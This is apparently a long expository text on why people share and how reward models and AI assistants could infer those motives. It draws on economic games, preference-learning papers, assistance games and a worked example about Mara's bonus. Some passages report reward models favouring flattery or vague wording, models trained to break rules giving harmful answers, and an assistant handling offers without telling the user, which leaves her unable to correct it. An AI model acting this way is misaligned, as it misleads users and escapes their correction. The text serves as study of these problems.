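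Social image could have mattered too. Participants knew they were in a study and had no reason to think the other player was a bot that wouldn't mind being ignored. Looking generous also cost them no money, since everyone received a fixed payment (2 dollars on the main recruitment platform) however many soups they delivered.

Reciprocity could explain why sharing rose in the third round, but not why participants shared in the first, when nobody had helped them yet. If participants thought they were playing with the same person again, they may have been returning a favor. If they thought it was somebody new, they may have been passing the kindness on or following what they had learned was the custom in this game. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* (Tsvetkova and Macy, 2014) describes an online experiment that separated receiving help from observing it. Receiving help could make people more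 generous to others, while observing it could make them less generous, especially if they had received none. This is some evidence that participants in the kitchen game weren't merely copying a custom.

A more mundane explanation is that the helpful bot showed participants what the bridge was for. Taking the long walk was not enough by itself, since the participants the bot didn't help had taken it too.

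Whatever caused the rise did not affect the learned rewards, which came from the first round alone. The rewards also have no feature for whether a person had received help, so they cannot explain why the two halves of the sample behaved differently in the third round.

### A different recipient

These motives lead to different donations when the recipient changes. In the table's starting case, the recipient is poorer than the agent, has helped it before and has asked for money while others watch. Each column changes one of these facts.

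| Motive | The recipient is richer than the agent | The recipient refused to help the agent earlier | The recipient has not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Gives less, or nothing | Gives | Gives |
| Inequity aversion | Gives nothing | Gives | Gives |
| Reciprocity | Gives less, or nothing | Gives nothing | Gives |
| Norm of helping | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
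| Compliance with a request | Gives | Gives | Gives nothing |
| Social image | Gives less if observers expect less | Gives less if observers would excuse it | Gives less if only a refusal looks bad |
| The learned reward | Gives only to prevent a balance of zero | No change | No change |

The learned reward depends on whether the recipient has any of the resource, not on how much. A recipient with 1 unit counts the same as one with 1,000, so the agent has a reason to donate only if the recipient might run out. Suppose the agent has 20 units and the recipient has 10. An agent with enough guilt, in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, would give 5 to make them equal, but the learned reward doesn't increase when that gap closes.

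It can't respond to a refusal or a request, because neither the 18 numbers in the kitchen game nor the two features in the donation task record them.

The original donation task already has no request and no earlier favor. If people in the kitchen had shared only because the bot asked, the right translation of "other agent has onion" would have been "I have met a request", and an agent with that reward would never donate, because nobody asks. If they had shared because the bot was behind, the translation would have been "someone worse off has caught up a little", and the agent would donate until the balances were equal. The kitchen data are compatible with both of these translations and with the altruistic one the researchers chose, so the agent behaves altruistically in the donation task partly because of their choice.

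This matters less for Oliveira and colleagues' goal, which was to build agents that reproduce a group's average behavior and apply it elsewhere. In the original kitchen, the learned rewards did put the two groups in the right order. The researchers acknowledge that they measured behavior but not participants' beliefs or intentions, that they designed the features for this one game, and that money at stake might have changed the difference between the groups. They recommend giving the donation task to Latino and white participants, and say that a mismatch with the agents would mean the AI is culturally misaligned. To show how much context can matter, they cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

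In a University of Washington press release (2025), senior researcher Rajesh Rao suggests a more ambitious use, in which a company would fine-tune a model to learn a culture's values before deploying it there. The deployed assistant would meet rich people, unhelpful people and people who don't ask for help, so it would need to know why the group shares.

### Small changes that would separate the motives

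The researchers recorded both scores throughout the game, so they could add the gap between them as a feature and refit the rewards without new participants. But the result would be hard to interpret because sharing lowers a participant's score and raises the bot's. A better test would give the bot a 100-point head start in a random half of the games. The bot would then almost always be ahead, but an onion would save it as many steps as before. Participants who shared to reduce inequality should stop sharing, while those who wanted the bot to deliver more soups could continue. Shortening the bot's walk would be a worse test because it would also make each onion less useful.

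To separate need from asking, the bot could stay silent a random half of the times it now calls for help. To test for reciprocity, the experimenters could tell some participants that their third-round partner is the player from the second round and tell others that it is someone new. Another group could watch a different player receive help, as in Tsvetkova and Macy's experiment, to see whether they pick up a custom. A machine that sometimes puts onions on the bridge would test for concern about image, like the random device in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment.

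The reward also needs a feature for each of these changes. Otherwise the program would average over them, as it did with gender.

The silent bot would probably be the easiest test to run. The original experiment produced about ten segments per participant. Suppose people share 20 percent of their onions when the bot calls and 12 percent when it is silent, which would give the same overall rate of 16 percent. With 2,958 segments, half of them silent, that difference would be about six times its standard error if the segments were independent. But each participant would contribute only about five segments of each kind, which is too few to tell whether that person shares because the bot asked.

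## What reward models learn from comparisons of generous and selfish options

Participants in the kitchen game lost cooking time when they shared an onion, but the people whose judgments train a reward model usually give up nothing. A rater reads two options, such as one reply in which an assistant splits Mara's bonus evenly with Jon and another in which it keeps the whole bonus for her, and picks the better one. These comparisons can cover more situations than records of behavior, because a developer can write any situation into the prompt, including private splits that Mara has never faced. But the reward model can use only what the text contains, and developers usually pool the judgments of many people.

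### When the record leaves out the audience

Suppose people prefer giving whenever others can see the split, and keeping whenever nobody can. The prompts don't mention whether there was an audience, but 80 percent of the comparisons come from cases that had one. Giving therefore wins 80 percent of the comparisons, and the logistic formula fits this with a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39 points in favor of giving. The model also scores giving 1.39 points higher in private, where everybody prefers keeping. If only half of the cases had an audience, the difference would be ln 1 = 0, and the model would wrongly score giving and keeping equally in both situations, like the outcome-only reward fitted to Mara's public and private splits.

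The learned difference therefore depends on how often somebody happened to be watching when the developer collected the data.

Recording whether each choice had an audience solves the problem, provided that the model allows an audience to change the value of giving relative to keeping. If the model adds 2 points to every option when people are watching, the points cancel when the options are compared. If instead giving is worth a points more than keeping in private and a + b points more with an audience, private comparisons determine a and public comparisons determine a + b.

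If the data contain no private cases, the developer can learn only the sum a + b, as with altruism and image when the team watched every split. If giving wins 95 percent of public comparisons, for example, a + b is about 3, and all four rows of the table fit the data equally well.

| Value of giving (a) | Extra value with an audience (b) | Giving wins in public | Giving wins in private |
|---|---|---|---|
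| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 82% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| −3 | 6 | 95% | 5% |

A training program will still return one answer. If it penalizes the squares of a and b, as many do, that answer is the second row, which predicts that people will prefer giving in 82 percent of private comparisons. That prediction comes from the penalty, because nobody has compared any private splits.

### Hidden context

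Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a missing detail of this kind "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's comparisons but doesn't reach the reward model. Hidden context can also be the rater's identity or the standard the rater applies. In their example, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on everyone's feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

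They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common, and a model that can give each option any score.

A reward model trained on comparisons can miss how strong a preference is. Suppose giving is 1 point better than keeping in the 80 percent of cases with an audience, and 10 points worse in the other 20 percent. On average, giving is 1.2 points worse. But if raters always pick the option they prefer, giving still wins 80 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher than keeping.

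Adding a third option can also reverse the order of the first two. Suppose a prompt doesn't mention an audience, and 60 percent of raters imagine the team watching while 40 percent imagine a private split. Raters who imagine the team watching prefer an even split to keeping everything, and the others prefer the reverse, so the even split ranks first. When a token gift of 1 is added, the raters who imagine the team watching like it least because it looks insulting, while the others still like the even split least. The even split wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each alternative. Keeping everything wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the even split and all of its comparisons with the token gift, which averages 70 percent, so the reward model now ranks it first.

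The first group could prevent this by pretending to prefer the token gift to keeping everything, which would lower the average for keeping to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

They partly remedy this by estimating a spread of possible scores for each option instead of one number. A wide spread is a sign that something relevant may be missing. In a dataset that mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, the method detected where the two standards conflicted. But it would not identify the audience as the missing detail in Mara's case. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the spreads, since doubling every average score and every spread leaves all predictions unchanged. It resolves this by adding two judgments about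 each option on its own, in effect whether the option clears a lower bar and whether it clears a higher one.

Rankings of three or more options contain more information than pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of the raters prefer a gift of 50 to one of 20, and 20 to nothing, while the other half have the opposite order. Each option wins half of its comparisons, as it would if everyone picked at random. But if raters rank all three options, 20 always comes second, which would happen only a third of the time if they ranked at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that, in general, identifying hidden types of raters requires rankings of at least three options.

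*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the possibility that disagreement might also come from raters who have no preference but must choose anyway. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a separate reward function for each hidden group and uses the prompt to estimate which group a comparison comes from. This approach could help with Mara's bonus if the prompts hinted at the audience, for example by mentioning a team meeting.

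### Who compares what

Even a reward model that takes the audience as an input can misrepresent why people give. Suppose half of an assistant's users always prefer sharing and the other half always prefer keeping, whether or not anyone is watching. Users write their own prompts, and the sharers write 80 percent of the prompts about public splits but only 20 percent of those about private ones. Giving then wins 80 percent of public comparisons and 20 percent of private ones. The model learns to score giving 1.39 points above keeping in public and 1.39 points below it in private, as if people gave for the sake of their image.

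Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this confounding, because a trait of the user affects both the prompt and the preference. They apply to reward models the standard assumptions of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. One assumption, unconfoundedness, is that the options users compare are unrelated to their preferences. If the developer assigned prompts at random, giving would win half of the comparisons in public and half of those in private, and the false effect of the audience would disappear.

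Another assumption, positivity, is that every combination of prompt and options has some chance of appearing. No dataset can contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only that every combination of the underlying features appears, as long as those features include everything that affects the reward. For Mara, the features might be the size of the gift, the audience and Jon's earlier help. If different kinds of users have different goals, every combination has to appear for each kind of user.

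The researchers tested what happens when two features of an answer, its truthfulness and how well it follows instructions, are strongly correlated. They set the true reward to be one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained reward models on datasets with different correlations between the two features, then tested them on answers where the correlation was negative. Models trained on uncorrelated data picked the better answer 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for models trained on data with a correlation of 0.9. On new answers that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation in the full original dataset was 0.63.

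In a second experiment, half of the simulated users cared about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three models tested scored just below 55 percent on the other group's prompts, where guessing would give 50. Mixing the prompts helped, as did a training method that discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a clue, but that method could not make up for combinations of user group and prompt type that never occurred.

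### Features that people do not value

Comparisons can also teach a reward model to score answers on features that have little to do with the rater's reasons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, they compared reward models' preferences with the majority judgment of three people on 100 pairs.

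The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases involving vagueness or technical language. Across the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and 0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The training data may partly explain this difference. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, for example, raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. Training on extra pairs in which the rewritten answer counted as worse reduced the disagreement to 32.5 percent.

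The same thing could happen with Mara's bonus, even though none of these features concerns generosity. Replies that advise sharing are probably warmer in tone than replies that advise keeping the money. A reward model might learn to score replies by their warmth, and then prefer one that thanks Jon profusely but gives him nothing. A developer could check for this by having both raters and the model compare two replies that propose the same split in different words.

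### What a rater's answer reports

A rater who calls the even split better gives up no money by saying so, and may mean only that it is the appropriate thing to do. In Krupka and Weber's formula, if Mara puts a weight of 20 on appropriateness, keeping everything scores 100 − 20 = 80 and the even split scores 50 + 20 = 70, so she keeps the money. If she rates the same two options with someone else's money at stake, only their appropriateness matters, and she picks the even split. A reward model trained on her ratings would share bonuses that she would have kept. Lugrin and colleagues found that people's own ratings predicted their choices poorly, so the gap between ratings and choices can be large.

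This matters if the assistant is supposed to divide the money as Mara would, or to work out why she gives. It may not matter to a developer who only wants an assistant to behave appropriately.

Raters may also be thinking of the people who will read their answers or the system that will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that people who believe they are training a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they want it to have.

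Their own experiments show that the question people answer matters too. People compared short stretches of a driving game where drivers earn points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. They could judge a stretch by the points it earned or by the quality of the driver's decisions, and these standards can favor different stretches. Showing people the calculations behind one standard, or training them to use it, brought their answers close to it. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was significant only for some standards and settings. A rater comparing two ways of handling Mara's bonus could likewise judge how much Jon ended up with or how considerate her decision was, and a reward model would treat both answers as the same kind of evidence.

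People also apply somewhat different standards to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate the appropriateness of 11 ways to divide £10 in a dictator game. Half rated a person's choices, and half rated the choices of a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. The study used Krupka and Weber's method, so the ratings describe what people think others approve of. Participants rated the language model's offers as less appropriate than a person's, although the most common response was the same. Ratings of how an assistant divides money are therefore imperfect evidence of what people consider appropriate for Mara, and even weaker evidence of what she wants.

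### What language adds

Text can also supply context that a list of payoffs leaves out. A prompt can mention that nobody will find out about the bonus, that Jon covered for Mara last month, or that her new team doesn't share. A rater can explain the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting such explanations to learn about goals that developers cannot observe.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested this with simulated robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026). In one example, a person always prefers a robot that picks up a large red box over one that picks up a small blue box. These choices could reflect a preference about size or color, and the statement "because it picks up the large box" makes clear that size matters.

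The method represents both the robot's behavior and the stated reason as vectors (lists of numbers). It splits the behavior vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part that doesn't, then trains the reward so that the first part accounts for the preference. Reward models trained with reasons were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when the old correlations no longer held.

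Suppose Mara's even split gives Jon 1 more unit of benefit than keeping everything would, and earns her 1 more unit of approval from the team. Without a stated reason, a program could attribute her preference to either. If she says she split the money because Jon needed it, the method attributes her preference to the benefit and still ranks the even split higher in private. If she says the team would have noticed, the method attributes her preference to approval and no longer ranks the even split higher in private. But a language model may be worse at distinguishing "kind to Jon" from "looks kind to Jon" than size from color.

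### How well language models infer values

A general-purpose language model might be able to infer what Mara values from her choices without special training. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on a similar task in *Deep Value Benchmark*. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user with a consistent preference. For example, the user might choose an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict which agent the user would choose if the writing styles were swapped.

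The models predicted that the user would follow the value in 30 percent of cases and the style in the rest. Giving them more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Explicitly telling them to base their predictions on the value raised the figure to 33 percent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

The value and the style always went together in the examples, so predictions based on either one fit the data. The scores therefore measure which of the two a model follows, and are not error rates in the usual sense. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this complete overlap a worst case and note that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The values included benevolence and conformity, which are close to altruism and norm compliance, but the benchmark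 doesn't test how a model chooses between two motives for the same act.

Other experiments examine how language models play economic games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes one by Phelps and Russell, in which instructions to be altruistic or selfish changed how much models donated in dictator games. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also varied the instructions that models received before dividing money. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) put three older chatbots in trust games and found that their reactions to rule changes seemed random. An assistant may thus be able to act out a motive named in its instructions, but identifying Mara's motive from her record is a different task.

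Training a model on the same rules with different reasons can also test whether reasons affect its later behavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this with a small open model and five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and favoring America. In one version, the rules came with no reasons. In another, they applied because the model's constitution assigned them. In a third, the four rules other than favoring America were derived from American interests.

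When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, the second version's explanations referred to its constitution and the third's to outcomes for America. But after further training that rewarded breaking the rules, the three versions gave harmful answers at overlapping rates and differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret those rules to excuse breaking them. The evidence is mixed, and it concerns a model's own rules, not its beliefs about a user.

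There seems to be no published test of whether language models can tell the five motives apart. No one seems to have trained reward models on the same gifts with five different stated reasons and then checked whether they scored private gifts, gifts to richer people or gifts under a new custom differently.

### Asking Mara

Mara's assistant could ask why she gave Jon 50. How much her answer reveals depends on what people with other motives would say. Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to altruism and social image, and that 90 percent of altruistic givers would say they wanted Jon to have the money. Suppose also that 80 percent of people who gave for their image would say the same, because it sounds better or they believe it. Hearing this answer would then raise the probability of altruism only from 50 to 53 percent.

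A less flattering answer, such as "I didn't want to look greedy," would be more informative. If 10 percent of image-conscious givers and 1 percent of altruists would give that answer, hearing it raises the probability that the giver was motivated by social image from 50 to 91 percent. But few people would give it, so most conversations would leave the assistant about as unsure as before.

The assistant could also describe the missing case and ask Mara whether she would share a bonus that nobody else knew about. Her answer would help if it matched what she would do. But she can say yes without giving up any money, and the assistant hears her answer, so it is closer to a rater's public judgment than to a private gift.

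## What an assistant does when it has the motive wrong, and how it can act while unsure

Mara's assistant has to act on some guess about why she gives, even if her record and answers haven't settled the question. It could face four new tasks. In the first, a shop refunds 100 to Mara, and only she and the assistant know about it. In the second, the firm offers to triple whatever she gives Jon out of a bonus of 100. In the third, she has to divide another bonus with a colleague who has never helped her. In the fourth, she moves to the team where earners keep their bonuses and has to divide one with a new colleague who has already helped her.

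Each task otherwise resembles the original bonus. The table shows how much Mara would give out of her 100 under the same five reward functions as before. It assumes that the old team's sharing rule covers refunds and requires her to hand over half the money, even if the firm then triples it. The old team also judges her by the amount she hands over, and the new team hardly thinks less of people who keep a bonus.

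| True motive | Unseen refund | Tripled gift | Colleague who never helped | New team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Inequity aversion | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Reciprocity | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Social image | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Norm compliance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The next table shows the assistant's errors, with the motive it infers in the rows and Mara's true motive in the columns. Each cell lists the four tasks in the same order. A plus sign marks money the assistant gives away but Mara would have kept, and a minus sign marks money it keeps but she would have given. A 0 means the mistake is harmless because the two motives lead to the same gift.

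| Inferred motive | Altruism | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity | Social image | Norm compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Correct | 0, +25, 0, 0 | 0, 0, +50, 0 | +50, 0, 0, +50 | 0, 0, 0, +50 |
| Inequity aversion | 0, −25, 0, 0 | Correct | 0, −25, +50, 0 | +50, −25, 0, +50 | 0, −25, 0, +50 |
| Reciprocity | 0, 0, −50, 0 | 0, +25, −50, 0 | Correct | +50, 0, −50, +50 | 0, 0, −50, +50 |
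| Social image | −50, 0, 0, −50 | −50, +25, 0, −50 | −50, 0, +50, −50 | Correct | −50, 0, 0, 0 |
| Norm compliance | 0, 0, 0, −50 | 0, +25, 0, −50 | 0, 0, +50, −50 | +50, 0, 0, 0 | Correct |

In 44 of the 80 combinations of a wrong motive and a task, the assistant does exactly what Mara would have done. An assistant that confuses altruism with norm compliance could go years without giving a wrong gift, because the mistake has no effect until she changes teams. The largest error here is confusing reciprocity with social image, which misplaces 150 over the four tasks.

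Mara pays in the cases with a plus sign, and the other person goes without in those with a minus sign. Jon can't complain about a refund he never heard of, so a developer who relies on complaints will probably hear more about money wrongly given than about money wrongly kept.

### Appeals, offers and customs

The assistant also decides which requests reach Mara. If it believes she is an altruist, it will pass on every charity appeal and office collection, since an altruist would want to know who needs help. An image-conscious Mara would rather not be asked, like the dictators who paid to leave the game unnoticed. Her reward function is x + 60·(estimate). She starts with 100 in money and an estimate of 0.5 from colleagues who have never seen her respond to an appeal, for a total of 130 points. Once they know that an appeal has reached her, she gets 110 points if she gives 50 and 100 points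 if she refuses. She gives, and ends up 20 points worse off than if the assistant had deleted the message.

Both altruism and concern for social image predict her gift, so it doesn't show which one motivated her, or that the assistant was right to pass the appeal on. An assistant that counts every donation as a success will send her more and more appeals. It would learn more by offering her a way to mute them. An altruist has less reason to do that than someone who gives for social image, although a busy altruist might do it too.

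An assistant that mistakes altruism for inequity aversion may turn down gains for other people. If the firm offers Jon an extra 30 after an even split, at no cost to Mara, her score under the inequity-averse reward function falls from 50 to 50 − 0.6 × 30 = 32, so the assistant declines. It would also refuse an offer of 10 more for Mara and 30 more for Jon, because her score would be 60 − 0.6 × 20 = 48, which is still below 50. If it handles such offers without telling her, she cannot correct it.

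If the assistant mistakes norm compliance for a personal wish, it applies one group's rule in another group, much as Oliveira and colleagues' agents carried sharing from a kitchen into a donation task. On the earners-keep team, Mara then loses more than the 50 she hands over. Her new colleagues may find the gift embarrassing or feel obliged to share their own bonuses. Suppose they rate the appropriateness of the gift at −0.5 and of keeping a bonus at 1. With a γ of 30, the gift leaves her with 50 − 15 = 35 points, instead of the 130 she would have had by keeping the bonus.

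### Counting Jon's gain more than once

An assistant that works for the whole team has to combine several people's interests. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that learns what several people want and then maximizes the sum of their payoffs. This sum is less impartial than it looks if the payoffs already include people's concern for one another.

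Suppose the assistant infers that Mara's utility is her own outcome plus 0.5 times Jon's. Adding Jon's outcome gives

(Mara's outcome + 0.5 × Jon's outcome) + Jon's outcome = Mara's outcome + 1.5 × Jon's outcome.

Jon's gains now count one and a half times. If the assistant can give Mara a benefit of 12 or Jon a benefit of 10, it chooses Jon, because his 10 counts as 15. It would also choose 10 for Jon over 12 for Nadia, whom nobody on the team particularly likes. If four colleagues each put a weight of 0.5 on Jon's outcome, his gains count three times.

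The count rises further if people care about each other's whole utility. Suppose Mara's utility is m + 0.5 × Jon's utility and Jon's is j + 0.5 × Mara's utility, where m and j are their own outcomes. The two utilities then add up to 2(m + j), so Mara's and Jon's outcomes each count twice as much as those of anyone outside the friendship.

The inferred motive changes these numbers. If Mara has guilt and envy of 0.6, the sum is 0.4 × hers + 1.6 × Jon's while she is ahead of him, and 1.6 × hers + 0.4 × Jon's while she is behind, so whichever of them has less counts four times as much as the other. If she gives for her image or because of a norm, her reward has no term for Jon's outcome, so he counts once. An assistant that mistakes her image concern for altruism therefore gives Jon extra weight in decisions that have nothing to do with generosity. The extra weight may not help him if the assistant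 is wrong about what he wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis saw this with the simulated kitchen partner whose added kindness did not benefit the chef.

### Sympathy and commitment

Whether 1.5 is the wrong number depends on what the extra 0.5 stands for. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) criticises the assumption that people always act in their own interest. It distinguishes narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment (as summarised by Peter and Schmid, 2005, in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). If Mara feels sympathy for Jon, his good fortune makes her better off too. If she acts from commitment, she helps him because she thinks she should, whether or not she gains anything by it.

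Suppose the firm triples her gifts, and she gives Jon 20 so that he receives 60. If her reward function puts a weight of 0.5 on his outcome, it counts a loss of 20 and a gain of 30, so it predicts the gift. Under sympathy, the 30 is a real benefit to her. She is better off by 10 and Jon by 60, a total gain of 70. Under commitment, the 30 describes how strongly she is moved to act, but nobody receives it. She is worse off by 20 and Jon is better off by 60, a total gain of 40. If the assistant could instead bring about a benefit of 50 for Nadia, it should choose the gift to Jon under sympathy and Nadia's benefit under commitment.

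Mara makes the same gift either way, so the assistant cannot tell from her record of gifts which total is right. It might help to know whether she would still give if she could never find out what became of Jon. Someone who gives only for the pleasure of seeing him do well would then have no reason to give, but someone with a commitment would still have one. But on another reading of Sen, the two differ in the person's reason for acting. A committed person can also end up happier on that reading, so the assistant would have to estimate her happiness separately from her motive.

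The other motives differ in whether acting on them benefits the giver. A gift made for image benefits the giver if it improves her reputation. Norm compliance can be a commitment, but some people follow a rule because breaking it would make them uncomfortable, and obeying brings them relief. Inequity aversion may likewise be discomfort at unequal outcomes or a belief that they are wrong.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, makes a similar distinction about what to include in a sum of everyone's welfare. He would count the happiness Mara feels at Jon's good fortune, because it is part of her welfare. He would leave out any further concern for Jon that doesn't affect her happiness, because Jon's welfare is already in the sum. On this view, the right total is 70 if Mara's motive is sympathy and 40 if it is commitment.

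### Should concern for others count?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to leave both out. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out his argument and the replies to it. Dworkin called a preference personal if it is about a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about what other people get. External preferences include both contempt for a group and affection for a friend. Dworkin argued that if they count, a person's chance of getting something depends partly on how well others like him, which is why Nadia loses to Jon. He argued that this is incompatible with treating everybody as an equal.

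The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarianism based on preferences, at first excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice but counted altruistic preferences, even though people favor their family and friends. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had come to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

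The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring these preferences is a kind of undercounting, because it denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang adds that calling something "double counting" doesn't show that it is wrong, because the second count is a mistake only if we have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase to summarize his argument, not to make it. Chang nevertheless thinks we have a good reason to leave out affection that favors some people over others, because it conflicts with the equal concern that made adding up everybody's interests attractive.

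He also thinks Dworkin goes too far. If we ignore every preference that rests on a moral belief, the time environmentalists spend on recycling looks like a pure loss for them, and a planner would have a reason to make them recycle less. An assistant that deleted the 0.5 from Mara's utility would treat her generosity as a similar distortion, keeping her whole bonus for her and counting this as a service.

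The assistant could respect both arguments by considering whose resources it is dividing. Mara's concern for Jon should guide it when it spends her own money, because the money is hers to give, but it should leave out how much she likes him when it assigns shifts or a training budget for the whole team. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, and BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short dictionary entry, notes that critics doubt whether a clear line exists. For example, Mara may want the firm to fund Jon's project partly because she would enjoy working on it.

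Harsanyi's narrower filter requires the assistant to remove envy and keep altruism, but choices between two-person allocations don't separate the two. In the earlier example, Mara, with an altruism weight of 0.3 and an envy weight of 0.5, made the same choices as Nadia, with an altruism weight of 0 and an envy weight of 0.2. Once the assistant removes envy, it values a unit for somebody richer at 0.3 on Mara's behalf and at 0 on Nadia's. It would then treat them differently because of weights it can't infer from their choices.

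### Acting before the motive is known

Often the assistant doesn't have to choose a motive. In the earlier calculation, after Mara split evenly in public and in private, social image had a probability of 0.03 and the other four motives had about 0.24 each. If a refund then arrives that nobody else knows about, those four motives all lead to a gift of 50, so the assistant can be 97 percent sure that 50 is the right gift without knowing which motive she has.

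When the likely motives favor different actions, the assistant has to weigh the possible errors. Suppose another unseen refund of 100 arrives, and the assistant now thinks Mara is inequity-averse with probability 0.7 and image-conscious with probability 0.3. If it keeps the refund and she is inequity-averse, she scores 40 instead of 50. If it gives Jon half and she cares only about her image, she loses 50 and gets nothing for it. The expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points for keeping and 0.3 × 50 = 15 for giving. The assistant should therefore keep the money, even though she probably has the motive that favors giving. Giving is better only when the probability of inequity aversion exceeds 5/6, or about 83 percent.

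But this treats a point under one reward function as equal to a point under the other. We can't justify that from Mara's choices, because doubling all her rewards together with the noise would leave every choice probability the same. We could compare the losses in money instead. An inequity-averse Mara who has kept 100 needs another 25 to be as well off as after an even split, since each extra unit is worth only 0.4 to her while she is ahead. In money, keeping has an expected loss of 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 and giving still has an expected loss of 15, so the assistant should give. The modeller has to choose how to compare the losses, and in a close case that choice can change what the assistant should do.

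### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises how a machine should act while it is unsure what somebody wants. In this setting, now called an assistance game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the person acts.

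This differs from copying the person's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns somebody wants coffee should not want coffee for itself. An assistant that copied Mara's concern for her image might likewise use her money to make itself look generous.

In their example, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it considers every θ equally likely, the average θ is 0.5, so 90 of one item is worth 45 on average and the mixture is worth 50. If the person's behavior shows that θ is below 1/3, the average falls to 1/6 and 90 staples are worth 75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will learn nothing more should maximize the reward given by the average θ. The formula fixes the scale of every candidate reward,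 so the problem of comparing points doesn't arise.

The person also has a reason to teach. Before the robot acts, she can make two items herself. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gains 4.1 from the robot's work by giving up 0.02 on her own. Standard IRL would misread her because it assumes she chooses as if nobody were learning from her. Mara might likewise split a trivial refund only to show the assistant what to do with larger ones. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that a person's best strategy depends on what the robot currently believes.

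The assistant should give even unlikely motives some probability. If it rounds the 0.03 for social image down to 0, no later evidence can raise it, because 0 stays 0 in every update. If it leaves it at 0.03, two refunds that she privately keeps would raise the probability of social image to about 66 percent, with the same noise as in the earlier calculation.

### When a question is worth asking

The assistant can also ask Mara what to do with the refund. Without an answer, its best choice has an expected loss of 7 points. A reliable answer would remove that loss, so asking is worthwhile if the burden of the interruption is less than 7 points. If that burden is 2, the assistant should ask about this refund but act without asking on a refund of 10, where the expected loss is only 0.7. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes the same interaction between uncertainty and stakes in conversations between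 people, where rational choice theory predicts that uncertainty should matter most when mistakes are serious. The assistant could also ask once for a standing instruction. If Mara expects ten refunds of 10 over the year, one answer avoids an expected loss of 7 points, and the burden of asking is still 2.

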